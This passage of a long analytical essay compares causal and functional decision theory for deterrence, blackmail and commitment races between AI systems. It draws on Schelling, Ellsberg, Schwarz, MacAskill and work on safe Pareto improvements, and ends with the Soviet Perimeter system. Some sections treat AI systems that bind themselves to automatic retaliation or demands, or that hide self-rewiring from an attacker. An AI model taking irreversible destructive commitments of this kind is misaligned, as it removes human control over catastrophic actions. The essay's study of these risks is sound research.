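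Rewriting itself before the theft wouldn't help the agent either, as long as the researcher steals the original version. If the researcher were going to steal the current code, a CDT agent would rewrite itself first, because the stolen copy would include the change.

A system that refuses to pay accepts −150 when it could have had −100, much as the retaliating defender accepts −105. In both cases, the loss is worth accepting only because of its effect on a prediction, which CDT leaves out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that designers can't just give an AI system CDT and rely on it to correct its own decision theory, because the system would resist some of the corrections.

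### Retaliating without any rewiring

TDT and FDT avoid the gap by changing what the agent holds fixed when it chooses. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* explains TDT with an ordinary causal diagram to which the agent adds a node for the output of its own decision procedure. Arrows run from this node to the agent's act and to any prediction made by working out what the procedure will do. A TDT agent imagines changing the output, so the prediction also changes in its calculation, whereas a CDT agent imagines changing only the act.

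The standard peaceful example is Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert and offers a ride into town for $1,000, payable on arrival. Nobody can enforce the payment. A CDT agent knows it would see no point in paying once it was safe, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it there. A TDT agent that has reached the town asks what would have happened if its procedure had produced a refusal. It concludes that it would have died in the desert, so it pays. It doesn't need to have foreseen the situation or bound itself in advance.

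An FDT agent that has just been attacked reasons in much the same way. It asks what its procedure should produce, given the attack. If the procedure produces retaliation, a forecaster with 95 per cent accuracy would probably have foreseen it, and the expected result is −5.25. The expected result of holding back is −95, so the agent retaliates. Both figures come from the first table, and a CDT agent would have called them irrelevant.

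Oddly, the −5.25 is an average over all the cases, including the 95 per cent in which no attack occurs, even though the agent can see that one has occurred. *Functional Decision Theory* explains that such an agent uses an observation to identify which of its possible outputs it is now choosing, here the response to an attack. It then values that output across all the cases, without using the observation to rule any out.

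Refusing to rule cases out isn't enough by itself. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a version of CDT that chooses a policy, a rule giving an act for every possible observation, and then follows it. Such an agent refuses to pay an ordinary blackmailer who predicts it from its present code. But it still pays in Retro Blackmail, because it evaluates the policy by its causal effects, and the policy has no causal effect on a copy of its code that the blackmailer already has. To refuse in that case, the agent must also treat the output of the blackmailer's simulation as changing with its own.

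Whether an FDT agent refuses or retaliates depends on how likely the attacker is to mispredict it. In the blackmail case described earlier, Fiona can pay $1,000 or let the blackmailer publish information that would cost her $1 million. If the blackmailer has a 0.09 per cent chance of wrongly expecting a refuser to pay, refusing costs her $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 payment, so she refuses. If the chance is above 0.1 per cent, the break-even point, she pays.

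In the deterrence example, suppose that half of all attackers are reckless and attack without consulting any forecast. A defender that always retaliates then averages about −55, and one that never does averages −97.5. An FDT agent that couldn't tell the attackers apart would therefore retaliate. Other attackers would rarely attack a known retaliator, so about 95 per cent of those it retaliated against would be reckless ones, whom nothing could have deterred. It would lose an extra 5 each time, knowing that retaliating was almost certainly useless. If it could recognise reckless attackers, it would not retaliate against them.

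*Functional Decision Theory* also argues more generally that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to act predictably as if one had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and an agent that acts this way gets the same protection without them. The paper also argues that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use, which CDT does not. Some causal decision theorists accept that their theory recommends its own replacement but don't regard this as a defect.

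### Whether the act is still a mistake

Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a one-time payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to face such a situation again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. He grants that people who refuse may be less likely to receive such letters, but this one has arrived, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

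Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. His more useful point is that who does better depends on what we count. Among agents already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count how seldom blackmailers approach them. An engineer who wants to build an agent that will have a good life should count this, but in his view it doesn't settle what the agent should do once it has been blackmailed. In the example, an engineer should build the defender that gets −5.25, but that defender would still be making a mistake if it retaliated, and would end up 5 worse off.

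Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent with different desires. A victim who follows CDT but has enough pride to prefer mutual ruin to submission will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave him alone. This is the desire for revenge discussed in earlier sections. If the engineer installs it before anyone copies the agent, the stolen copy will have it too, and the forecaster will correctly predict that the agent will refuse. A CDT agent built without the desire won't add it later to influence a forecaster who already has the copy. People with a temper have usually had it for a long time, so an attacker's old file on them will usually show it.

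Another of his cases targets how much an FDT agent imagines changing when it considers a different choice. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So under FDT he has children and is miserable, even though his decision does not cause his own birth. A CDT agent in his place would not have children and would be better off.

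The philosopher William MacAskill takes the point further in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, which will burn the agent to death if the agent takes that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and she left a note saying so. Nobody else is alive, and the agent will never face another predictor.

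Under FDT the agent should take the left box and burn. If its procedure produced "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in it, and the agent would have saved $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent should take the best option when it knows exactly what each will bring. Retaliating also violates this principle, because after the attack the defender knows that it will get −105 if it retaliates and −100 if it doesn't.

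A defender of FDT can answer that the agent in Bomb took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Before the prediction, the policy of taking the left box would have saved it $100 in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. That is a good reason to have had the policy, but the two sides disagree about whether it is also a reason to take the left box and burn to death when the agent knows the bomb is there. Bomb is therefore unlikely to change anyone's mind, though it does show how much an FDT agent might have to give up.

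*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* suggests another interpretation, in which the agent acts as if it can't tell whether it is really seeing the virus or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction. In the comments under his post, Schwarz replied to an argument of this kind that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. If a defender did doubt that it was real, even CDT could favour retaliation. Let h be its probability of being the attacker's simulation, and suppose it cares what happens to the original. By retaliating, it would save the original 100 if it is the simulation, but lose 5 if it is the original. So it should retaliate if 100h exceeds 5(1 − h), which means h is above about 4.8 per cent. But this works only if the attacker forecasts by running something that could have such doubts.

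Many forecasters predict an agent's choice without modelling its reasoning. MacAskill points out that a predictor might rely on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Such a predictor runs nothing like the agent's decision procedure, so an FDT agent would treat the link as a mere correlation and choose as a CDT agent does. This seems the right choice, since an English person who took one box would not change what the predictor thinks of the English. But it limits how much FDT can help a defender. An attacker that relies on general beliefs about democracies, or about countries of a certain size, has not modelled the defender's reasoning, so an FDT agent would have no more reason than a CDT agent to retaliate against it.

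Real intelligence services fall somewhere in between. They read a government's internal papers, study its past crises and try to imagine how its leaders think. MacAskill objects that somewhere along this range an FDT agent must switch abruptly from one choice to the other, and that no fact determines where. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign when ours doesn't and omits it when ours does. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means abroad. *Functional Decision Theory* admits that it has no general method for determining which things depend on a procedure's output. Without one, an attacker with an imperfect model can't be sure what an FDT defender would do, and the defender may not know either.

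### Blaming the lack of a way to bind oneself

Some philosophers defend CDT by arguing that a theory of choice is not at fault when an agent lacks a useful ability. They could say that the defender got −100 because it had no chance to bind itself before the attacker made the copy. Meacham examines a general form of this defence that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne put forward in 2004. He calls it the Binding Principle: if a theory gives a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

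In one example without a predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

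Meacham rejects the principle. An Eve who can bind herself has an extra option, so she faces a different problem, and showing that a theory's advice would have been good in one situation doesn't defend that advice in another. He grants a weaker principle, that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result if no theory could have avoided it without binding. But this doesn't rescue CDT, because other theories do avoid the disaster without binding. He constructs one, cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do. More exactly, the agent finds the complete strategy that looked best by its initial beliefs and values, and does what that strategy prescribes in its present situation.

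Meacham's rule comes in a causal and an evidential version. The evidential version counts a strategy as evidence of what predictors foresaw, so it would lead the defender to retaliate against the attacker who has the old copy. The causal version would presumably not, if the copy was made before the agent had the beliefs it uses to judge its strategies. Meacham admits that rules of this kind have strange results. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar would do best to go there and not drink, so under the rule she should go, even if she expects to give in and drink.

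The Binding Principle also fails to cover the most important case here. The defender whose enemy has a year-old copy of it is able to bind itself, but declines because CDT gives it no reason to. Meacham's agent declines for the same reason when the prediction was made before its birth. The defender's poor result therefore can't be due to an inability to bind itself.

Schwarz has a better defence, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which doesn't depend on binding. He discusses a puzzle from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. An agent plays a version of Newcomb's problem in which the open box is empty and the closed one may hold $100, and afterwards it must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet that the predictor was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that the predictor was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Under the form of CDT that Schwarz prefers, the agent takes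 one box and then bets that the predictor was right. Whatever the prediction was, the agent would have been $50 better off taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong.

Schwarz replies that the agent never had that choice, because it doesn't control its later bet when it takes the boxes, and it no longer controls the boxes when it bets. It should treat its acts at other times like the acts of another person, and nobody calls two people's reasoning flawed just because both would have gained by jointly doing something else. On this view, the defender's best plan can include retaliation even though its best act after the attack is to hold back. This is consistent, and it doesn't need the excuse that Meacham rejects. But the defender still ends up with −100, where an FDT agent would probably have had 0.

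### Loyalty to a commitment one would have made

A recent forum essay proposes to settle the dispute by reserving the word "rational" for the verdicts of CDT or one of its academic rivals, and treating FDT's verdicts as part of a separate subject, commitment theory. Everyone agrees that it is sometimes good to commit oneself in advance, so a person might make one very general commitment, always to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. The hitchhiker who has made this commitment sees no point in paying once at the cash machine, but pays anyway out of something like loyalty to an earlier self. In Bomb, the same loyalty leads a person to take the left box.

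The recommendations are the same as FDT's, but nobody has to believe that the act is the best one available, or that a choice can alter an old prediction. This account is a better description than the diagrams of how a person might come to retaliate. A commander could think the strike useless and still feel bound to carry it out. The account is also close to what Schwarz and Lewis accept, since both allow that it can be right to become an agent who will later act wrongly.

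But the essay treats the commitment as obviously worth making as soon as possible, and for a CDT agent this is true only of forecasts that the commitment can still affect. The defender in this section would lose 4.75 by making it today. The essay argues that people needn't worry about this, because hardly anyone else has predicted their earlier selves closely enough to tell whether they would later make the commitment. That is probably right about people, but it is less reassuring for a computer program, because someone else may have an unchanged copy of its first version.

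## When both sides can bind themselves or strike first

So far only the defender has been able to bind itself. The attacker could also bind itself, for example by setting its missiles to launch next week and destroying the controls that could stop them. It would then strike no matter what the defender did in the meantime. The table gives the attacker's payoff first and the defender's second.

| | Defender binds itself to retaliate | Defender stays unbound |
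|---|---|---|
| Attacker binds itself to strike | −100, −105 | 10, −100 |
| Attacker stays unbound | 0, 0 | 10, −100 |

The right-hand column is the same in both rows because even an unbound attacker strikes a defender that won't retaliate.

The game has two pure equilibria. In one, only the defender binds itself, and either side would fall from 0 to −100 by changing its choice. In the other, only the attacker binds itself. The defender would then get −105 instead of −100 by binding itself too, and the attacker can't get more than 10. In each of the remaining cells, one side could gain 100 by choosing differently.

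The side that visibly binds itself first gets the equilibrium it prefers. If the attacker binds first, the defender gets −105 by binding itself and −100 by not doing so, so it stays unbound. If the defender binds first, it deters the attack as before.

The two sides don't run equal risks, though. Suppose the defender can't tell whether the attacker has already bound itself. The defender should still bind itself if it sees more than a 4.8 per cent chance that the attacker can still stop, by the calculation for an imminent attack. Now suppose the attacker knows that the defender will bind itself unless it hears in time that the attacker is bound. The attacker gets 0 if it stays free. If it binds itself, it gets 10 when the news arrives in time and −100 when it doesn't, so it needs to be about 91 per cent sure that the news will arrive in time. A cautious attacker would stay free, but one that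 overestimates its chances might bind itself.

Schelling imagines a society in which everyone treats an offer made with the words "cross my heart" as final. When two people bargain over a house, the first to make such an offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. If they have to bargain by letter, and the words bind the writer as soon as he signs, the buyer may commit himself to $16,000 while the seller's commitment to $19,000 is already in the post. Both are then bound to different prices, so there is no sale. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, since nothing the other side writes can stop him from committing himself.

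### Commitment races

The contest is more even in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head straight for each other and each must either keep going or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can expect 5, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash and each gets −9.

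Agents that care only about the consequences of their acts are especially prone to such races. They give way to any commitment they learn of in time, so each has a reason to commit before it learns of the other's commitment. If the agents can read or simulate each other, one that works out what its opponent is committed to is in the position of the driver who has seen the other's steering wheel fly out, even if neither agent has done anything yet. The order that matters may therefore differ from the order in time. The agent might have done better to commit itself without thinking about its opponent at all.

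That leads to hasty commitments. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a post about preventing AI systems from making catastrophic commitments, points out that the earlier an agent commits itself, the less time it has to think about what matters. For example, it might never have considered that others could have a different idea of fairness.

Suppose two AI systems will have to divide 100 units of some resource. The first can use all of it, but the second has no use for more than 50. Each wants to protect itself from bullies, so it binds itself to fight anyone who demands more than a fair share. The second system defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains and here gives each of them 50. The first uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, here about 67 for the first system and 33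 for the second. When they meet, their demands add up to about 117, and they fight, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

A short delay in verifying commitments can be enough to cause a clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done so. Each could instead commit to demanding 60 per cent unless the other turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. But each might fear that the other would exploit this exception by demanding more, and so leave it out.

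### Ignoring threats, or giving in to them only sometimes

One response is to become an agent that ignores commitments made in order to exploit it. Yudkowsky argues for this in a passage quoted in *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, a question posted on LessWrong in May 2025. He adds a third option to the Prisoner's Dilemma, called Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. A player can threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates, while planning to betray the other anyway. Nobody would bother to threaten a rock like this, because a rock can't give in. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, and should respond to offers that benefit both sides but not to threats. This resembles FDT's reason for refusing to pay a blackmailer.

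In the example, a defender known to ignore the attacker's commitment would bind itself to retaliate. An attacker that foresaw this would not bind itself, because doing so would get it −100 instead of 0.

But the attacker can adopt the same rule. The defender would have no reason to threaten a rock with retaliation either, since retaliating would only lower its own payoff from −100 to −105. An attacker that refused to respond to such threats would therefore ignore the deterrent and strike. If both sides ignore each other's commitments, they end up in the top left cell. The rule helps only if they agree that the attack is the aggression and the retaliation a defence against it, and they can't determine that from the payoffs alone.

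A milder remedy is to give in only some of the time. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder considers $5 each fair and the proposer demands $6. If the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better with the fair offer. The responder still gets $4 most of the time, whereas refusing every unfair offer would leave it with nothing from this proposer.

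The same method works in Chicken. Suppose both drivers consider a payoff of 3 each fair, and one commits himself to daring. If the other swerves 85 per cent of the time, the committed driver expects 5 × 0.85 − 9 × 0.15, or 2.9, which is less than the 3 he would have got by cooperating. The other driver expects −0.5, which is worse than the 1 he would get by always swerving but far better than the −9 he would get by never swerving.

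The defender in the example can be even less firm. The one-in-ten chance of retaliation that deters an unbound attacker also makes it unprofitable for an attacker to bind itself, while lowering the defender's expected payoff by only 0.5.

However, the method doesn't prevent every clash between agents that disagree about fairness. If the first AI system demands 67 of the 100 units and the second considers 50 fair, the second should accept with a probability slightly below 75 per cent. About a quarter of such encounters would then end in a fight. The method also requires each side to know roughly what the other stands to gain, and it discourages only opponents that take the method into account when they choose their demands.

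### Why a better decision theory might not be enough

Even highly intelligent agents who see all this may not settle on a fair division. They probably could cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Each can commit to cooperating if and only if the other has made the same commitment. Even CDT agents can do this if they can read each other's code before they choose.

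Chicken poses a harder problem because the players want different agreements. Updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the strategy that would have looked best in advance, can keep an agent from making some foolish commitments, but it doesn't determine which of two agents should swerve. If each refuses to let its choice depend on what it learns about the other's demand, they are in the same position as players who can't see each other. With the payoffs above, daring is the better choice for an agent that thinks the other's chance of daring is below 1/6, so if two updateless agents both start with that belief, they will both dare and crash.

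They might avoid this if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as settling the other's. But two agents can accept the same decision theory and still start with different beliefs, notice different evidence or calculate with different shortcuts. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on compatible ideas of fairness. Evolution and experience may well favour fair demands, because more opponents accept them, and most capable agents may avoid disastrous fights. However, an agent can still find an unfair demand worth the risk if it thinks its opponent will probably back down.

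This also makes it hard to agree on a compromise beforehand. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 3. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, if each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and will reject the coin toss. Neither driver has a reason to admit expecting less.

They study agreements that avoid the question, called safe Pareto improvements, which leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. In their example, the second driver can also choose Concede, which gives him 0 and the first driver 8. He would never choose it, because swerving always gives him more. But conceding gives the drivers 8 in total, more than the 6 they get if both swerve, and they can share the 8 if they can make binding payments.

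They agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper, and to let the papers determine what they actually do and who pays whom. The agreement is set up so that each payoff is half the old one plus 2.5:

| What the papers say | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
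| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |

If both drivers write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash 5 times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. The incentives have the same structure as before, so each driver can expect both to write down what they would have done anyway. Both can see that neither will be worse off, even if they disagree about what they would have done.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the idea to computer programs that play on their owners' behalf. The programs keep their original demands, but "renegotiate" if these would lead to a bad outcome for both. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents' clashing demands would have led one to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fight for control, but without the device. The Center warns that agents may refuse to renegotiate if they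 expect a less destructive conflict to encourage higher demands.

This worry is serious in deterrence. If the two sides in the example merely agreed to make war less destructive, so that retaliation left the attacker with −50 instead of −100, the perceived chance of retaliation needed to deter the attacker would rise from 1/11 to 1/6. To keep the deterrent equally strong, the agreement would have to improve the attacker's other payoffs too. Enemies that expect missiles at any second are also unlikely to have time to negotiate such an agreement.

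### Punishing the rock

The person who posted the question about the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma objected to Yudkowsky's argument. Suppose someone threatens everybody and does use Nuke against rocks, to show that turning oneself into a rock is no protection. The threatener loses each time, but this may be worthwhile if other victims keep giving in. To the victim, the threatener is now the rock. The question, which nobody had answered, was whether a victim should then refuse and be destroyed along with the threatener, or give in.

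Yudkowsky had made an exception for opponents willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. The question turns that exception into a strategy, so it matters whether the strategy is worthwhile. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual betrayal 1, and that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Let s be the share of opponents that refuse every threat and always betray. The threatener gets −100 against these opponents and 3 against everyone else, for an average of 3 − 103s. If it made no threats, it could cooperate with everyone willing to do so and betray the rest, for an average of 2 − s. Threatening is better only if s is below 1/102, or just under 1 per cent.

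So very few stubborn victims would be enough to make the strategy unprofitable. This gives a population good reason to include some, but it doesn't help a single victim whose threatener has already bound itself. That victim gets 0 by giving in and −100 by refusing. If nobody has predicted its refusal and others can't observe it, a CDT agent should give in.

An FDT agent would refuse if it thought the threatener had predicted how victims like it would respond and would have left likely refusers alone. Refusing would be a mistake by the agent's own standards if the threatener would have made the threat regardless. To choose well, the agent has to know what determined the threatener's policy, and the threatener has an incentive to claim that nothing could have changed it. Giving in with 98 per cent probability would reduce the damage. The threatener would then expect 0.94 from each threat, less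 than the 2 it could get by cooperating, but a victim facing a threatener that ignored its policy would still lose 2 on average.

### Attacking before the other side is ready

A defender that starts to rewire itself in plain view gives the attacker a deadline. Suppose the attacker planned to strike next year, when its forces would be stronger. The attacker can wait as long as the defender stays unbound. Once it sees the rewiring begin, it has to strike before the work is finished or give up the attack.

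Let u be the chance that starting the work provokes such an attack, and q the chance of an attack on a defender that does nothing. If the finished binding always deters, starting is worth −100u and doing nothing is worth −100q. A defender that sees a 2 per cent chance of attack if it does nothing shouldn't start if starting would create a 5 per cent chance of one. If it already thinks an attack is more likely than not, it has much less to lose by provoking one.

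The defender therefore wants to hide the work until it is complete and then make it as conspicuous as possible. This is easier for a program that can change itself in a second than for a government that has to build silos. Secrecy is also risky, because an attacker that discovers half-finished preparations may mistake them for preparations to attack.

An armed defender could also strike first. Suppose this would destroy many of the attacker's missiles and leave the defender with −60. If an attack is otherwise certain, binding is worth 105p − 105, where p is the chance that it stops the attack, so binding is better than striking first only if p is above about 43 per cent. The threshold of about 5 per cent for last-moment binding therefore applies only to a defender that can't reduce its losses by striking first. But a defender that strikes first gets −60 even if no attack was coming, so one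 that can't bind itself should wait unless it thinks the chance of attack is above 60 per cent.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If each side can gain by striking first, both may strike even though neither wants a war. Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar may want only to leave, and the householder may want to let him. But each may think the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot.

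In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), he asked whether such fears could drive two rational players into war by feeding on each other. In his model, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth h, being the victim of one is worth −h, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Let P be the chance that the other side will attack even though it has no good reason to. Then

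EU(wait) = (1 − P) − P × h

EU(strike) = (1 − P) × h

Waiting is better if P is less than 1 − h. With h = 0.5, a side that puts P at 20 per cent gets 0.7 by waiting and 0.4 by striking, so it waits. At 60 per cent, it gets 0.1 by waiting and 0.2 by striking.

Schelling found that if both sides know these chances, their fears don't compound through cycles of "he thinks that I think". If neither chance reaches the limit, neither side has a reason to strike in self-defence, and each can see that the other has none. If either chance exceeds the limit, the side facing that danger strikes, and the other, foreseeing this, strikes too. The probability of war therefore either stays where it was or jumps to certainty.

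A small chance of an irrational attack on each turn can lead to a first strike, because the chances add up over time. At 2 per cent per turn, the chance of at least one such attack over 35 turns is more than 50 per cent. In a version of the game where the sides alternate turns, the side that moves first attacks at once if the total chance over the coming turns is too high.

Fear can still grow gradually in other ways. If the householder's hand shakes more when the burglar looks nervous, and the burglar notices, each becomes more likely to shoot by accident. Schelling found that rational decisions about warning systems can have a similar effect. A side that fears a surprise attack will want to act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to launch by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and may loosen its own standards. Both would be safer if they agreed not to loosen them, but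 neither can easily check what standard of evidence the other will use in a crisis.

The model implies that a country can benefit from being less able to surprise its enemy. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability Q, its value falls from h to Qh, and the limit on P rises to 1 − Qh. With h = 1.2, a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, so if such attacks always succeed, no value of P is low enough for both sides to wait. If only half of them succeed, both sides will wait as long as P is below 40 per cent. It can therefore make sense for a country to pay to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

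Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls the probability of enemy attack above which a side would rather strike first its "critical risk". It depends on two differences, which can be written as

critical risk = A / (A + B)

A is how much worse it is to start a war than to stay at peace. B is how much worse it is to wait and be hit than to strike when the other side is striking too. A side with a high critical risk won't strike unless it is nearly sure the other side will.

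Suppose A is 2 and B is 1, so that the critical risk is about 67 per cent. If the enemy acquires missiles that would be devastating in a first strike but are easy to destroy on the ground, waiting becomes more dangerous. If this raises B to 4, the critical risk falls to about 33 per cent. Ellsberg made this kind of objection to placing unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to the retaliation the Soviet Union could expect after a surprise attack, but given it more reason to fear an American first strike. Submarines and hardened missiles have the opposite effect, because they can survive to retaliate without making a first strike much more attractive.

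When a defender decides how to bind itself, its weapons matter as much as its resolve to use them. Schelling notes that 200 bombers safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which only a tenth would survive. The enemy also has less to fear from a first strike by the smaller force.

### Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or stag hunt?

The LessWrong readers who argued about CDT agents with nuclear weapons disagreed about which game such agents would be playing. Part of the disagreement comes from treating building weapons and firing them as one choice. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post comparing AI development with nuclear rivalry, separates the two. Suppose building weapons costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from the other. Building is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each country does better by building whatever the other does, but both end up with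 −1 if both build and 0 if neither does.

The post argues that the decision whether to fire the weapons is usually a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and each wants to hunt the stag only if the other will. Similarly, neither country wants to strike if the other holds back, because it would suffer retaliation. But if the other is going to strike, each does better to strike too and destroy some of the other's missiles.

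The answer depends on whether striking is worthwhile when the opponent holds back, and whether it helps when the opponent is about to strike. In the table, each side can both attack and defend. The numbers are one side's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

| | Neither strikes | Only this side strikes | Only the other strikes | Both strike | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retaliation; striking destroys some incoming missiles before launch | 0 | 10 | −100 | −60 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
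| No retaliation; striking gives no protection | 0 | 10 | −100 | −105 | Chicken |
| Both bound to retaliate; striking first weakens the reply | 0 | −40 | −105 | −80 | Stag hunt |
| Both bound to retaliate; nothing weakens the reply | 0 | −100 | −105 | −105 | "Harmony" |

In the last game, which the post calls Harmony, striking is never better than holding back. The post adds that real retaliatory forces are never perfectly secure, so the stag hunt is the more realistic model of two countries that would retaliate.

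Two unbound CDT agents, however, would not retaliate, so they belong in the top two rows. If striking offers some protection, both fire at once, as the commenter on LessWrong claimed. If it offers none, they are playing Chicken, and each fires if it thinks the chance of the other firing is below 2/3. Only one of them might fire, but peace is not an equilibrium, because either could gain 10 by firing.

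The claim assumes that each agent would gain by destroying the other. One reader objected that there may be no such gain. Suppose that fallout and lost trade turn the 10 into −1. Neither agent then has a reason to fire in the second row. The first row becomes a stag hunt, in which peace is possible but precarious. Starting a war is worse than peace by only 1, while waiting to be hit is worse than striking at the same time by 40, so the critical risk is 1/41. Either agent would therefore fire if it saw more than about a 2.4 per cent chance that the other would, even though neither has anything to gain from war.

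CDT agents with time to prepare can do better by binding themselves to retaliate. Both can do this without a clash because each is bound to strike only if the other strikes first, whereas two drivers who both throw away their steering wheels will crash. This moves the agents to the third row, where the critical risk is 40/65, or about 62 per cent. If their weapons are safe enough to put them in the fourth row, neither has a reason to strike first even if it is certain the other will.

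## Automatic retaliation in practice, and the cost of error

Two countries that are both bound to retaliate stay at peace only while each can tell a real attack from a false alarm. A satellite's sensors may register reflected sunlight as a missile launch, and a machine that retaliated on that signal would start a war that nobody wanted.

### How much error a defender can afford

Suppose an unbound defender faces a 10 per cent chance of attack over some period, and binding itself to retaliate would prevent 90 per cent of attacks. If it stays unbound, its expected payoff is 0.1 × (−100), or −10. If it binds itself, the chance of attack falls to 1 per cent, but it retaliates if attacked, so its expected payoff is 0.01 × (−105), or −1.05, which is 8.95 better than staying unbound.

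Now let m be the chance that, over the same period, the bound defender retaliates although nobody has attacked. The country it strikes hits back, and the defender ends up with −105. Binding is then worth

8.95 − 105m

which is positive only if m is below about 8.5 per cent. More generally, if a is the chance of attack on an unbound defender, the gain is 89.5a − 105m, so m has to stay below about 0.85a.

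| Chance of attack if unbound | Gain from binding without errors | Highest tolerable chance of mistaken retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.75 | 43% |
| 10% | 8.95 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 0.895 | 0.85% |
| 0.1% | 0.0895 | 0.085% |

The limit of 8.5 per cent is high because it assumes a very high risk of attack. If the chance of attack is one in a thousand, a machine with a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake exceeds the limit more than tenfold.

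The calculation assumes that an unbound defender never strikes by mistake. If it might, m is only the risk that binding adds. The calculation also assumes that the other side doesn't react to the danger of a mistake, although a country that fears an error-prone machine may want to destroy it first. Finally, it counts only the defender's own losses. A defender that gave the other country's loss of 100 the same weight as its own would count a mistake as a loss of 205, and its limit would fall from 8.5 to about 3.9 per cent (leaving aside what an attacker gains from a successful attack).

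The limit applies to each period separately, so it can make sense to leave the machine off most of the time. Suppose it has a 0.5 per cent chance of misfiring in any month when it is on, which lowers the defender's expected payoff by about 0.5. The protection is worth about 0.04 in a calm month with a 0.05 per cent chance of attack, and about 4.5 in a crisis month with a 5 per cent chance. The defender should switch the machine on for the crisis, unless the crisis also makes errors much more likely.

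### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

The best-known real attempt to guarantee retaliation is the Soviet system Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. David Hoffman, who wrote a book about it, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. A decapitating strike would kill the leaders before they could order a response. In the example, such a strike would give the attacker 10, the same payoff as attacking a defender that saw no point in retaliating.

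*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by the nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig, explains how Perimeter's command rockets broadcast the launch order and the necessary codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Missiles in silos can then launch without their crews, even if every other line of communication has failed.

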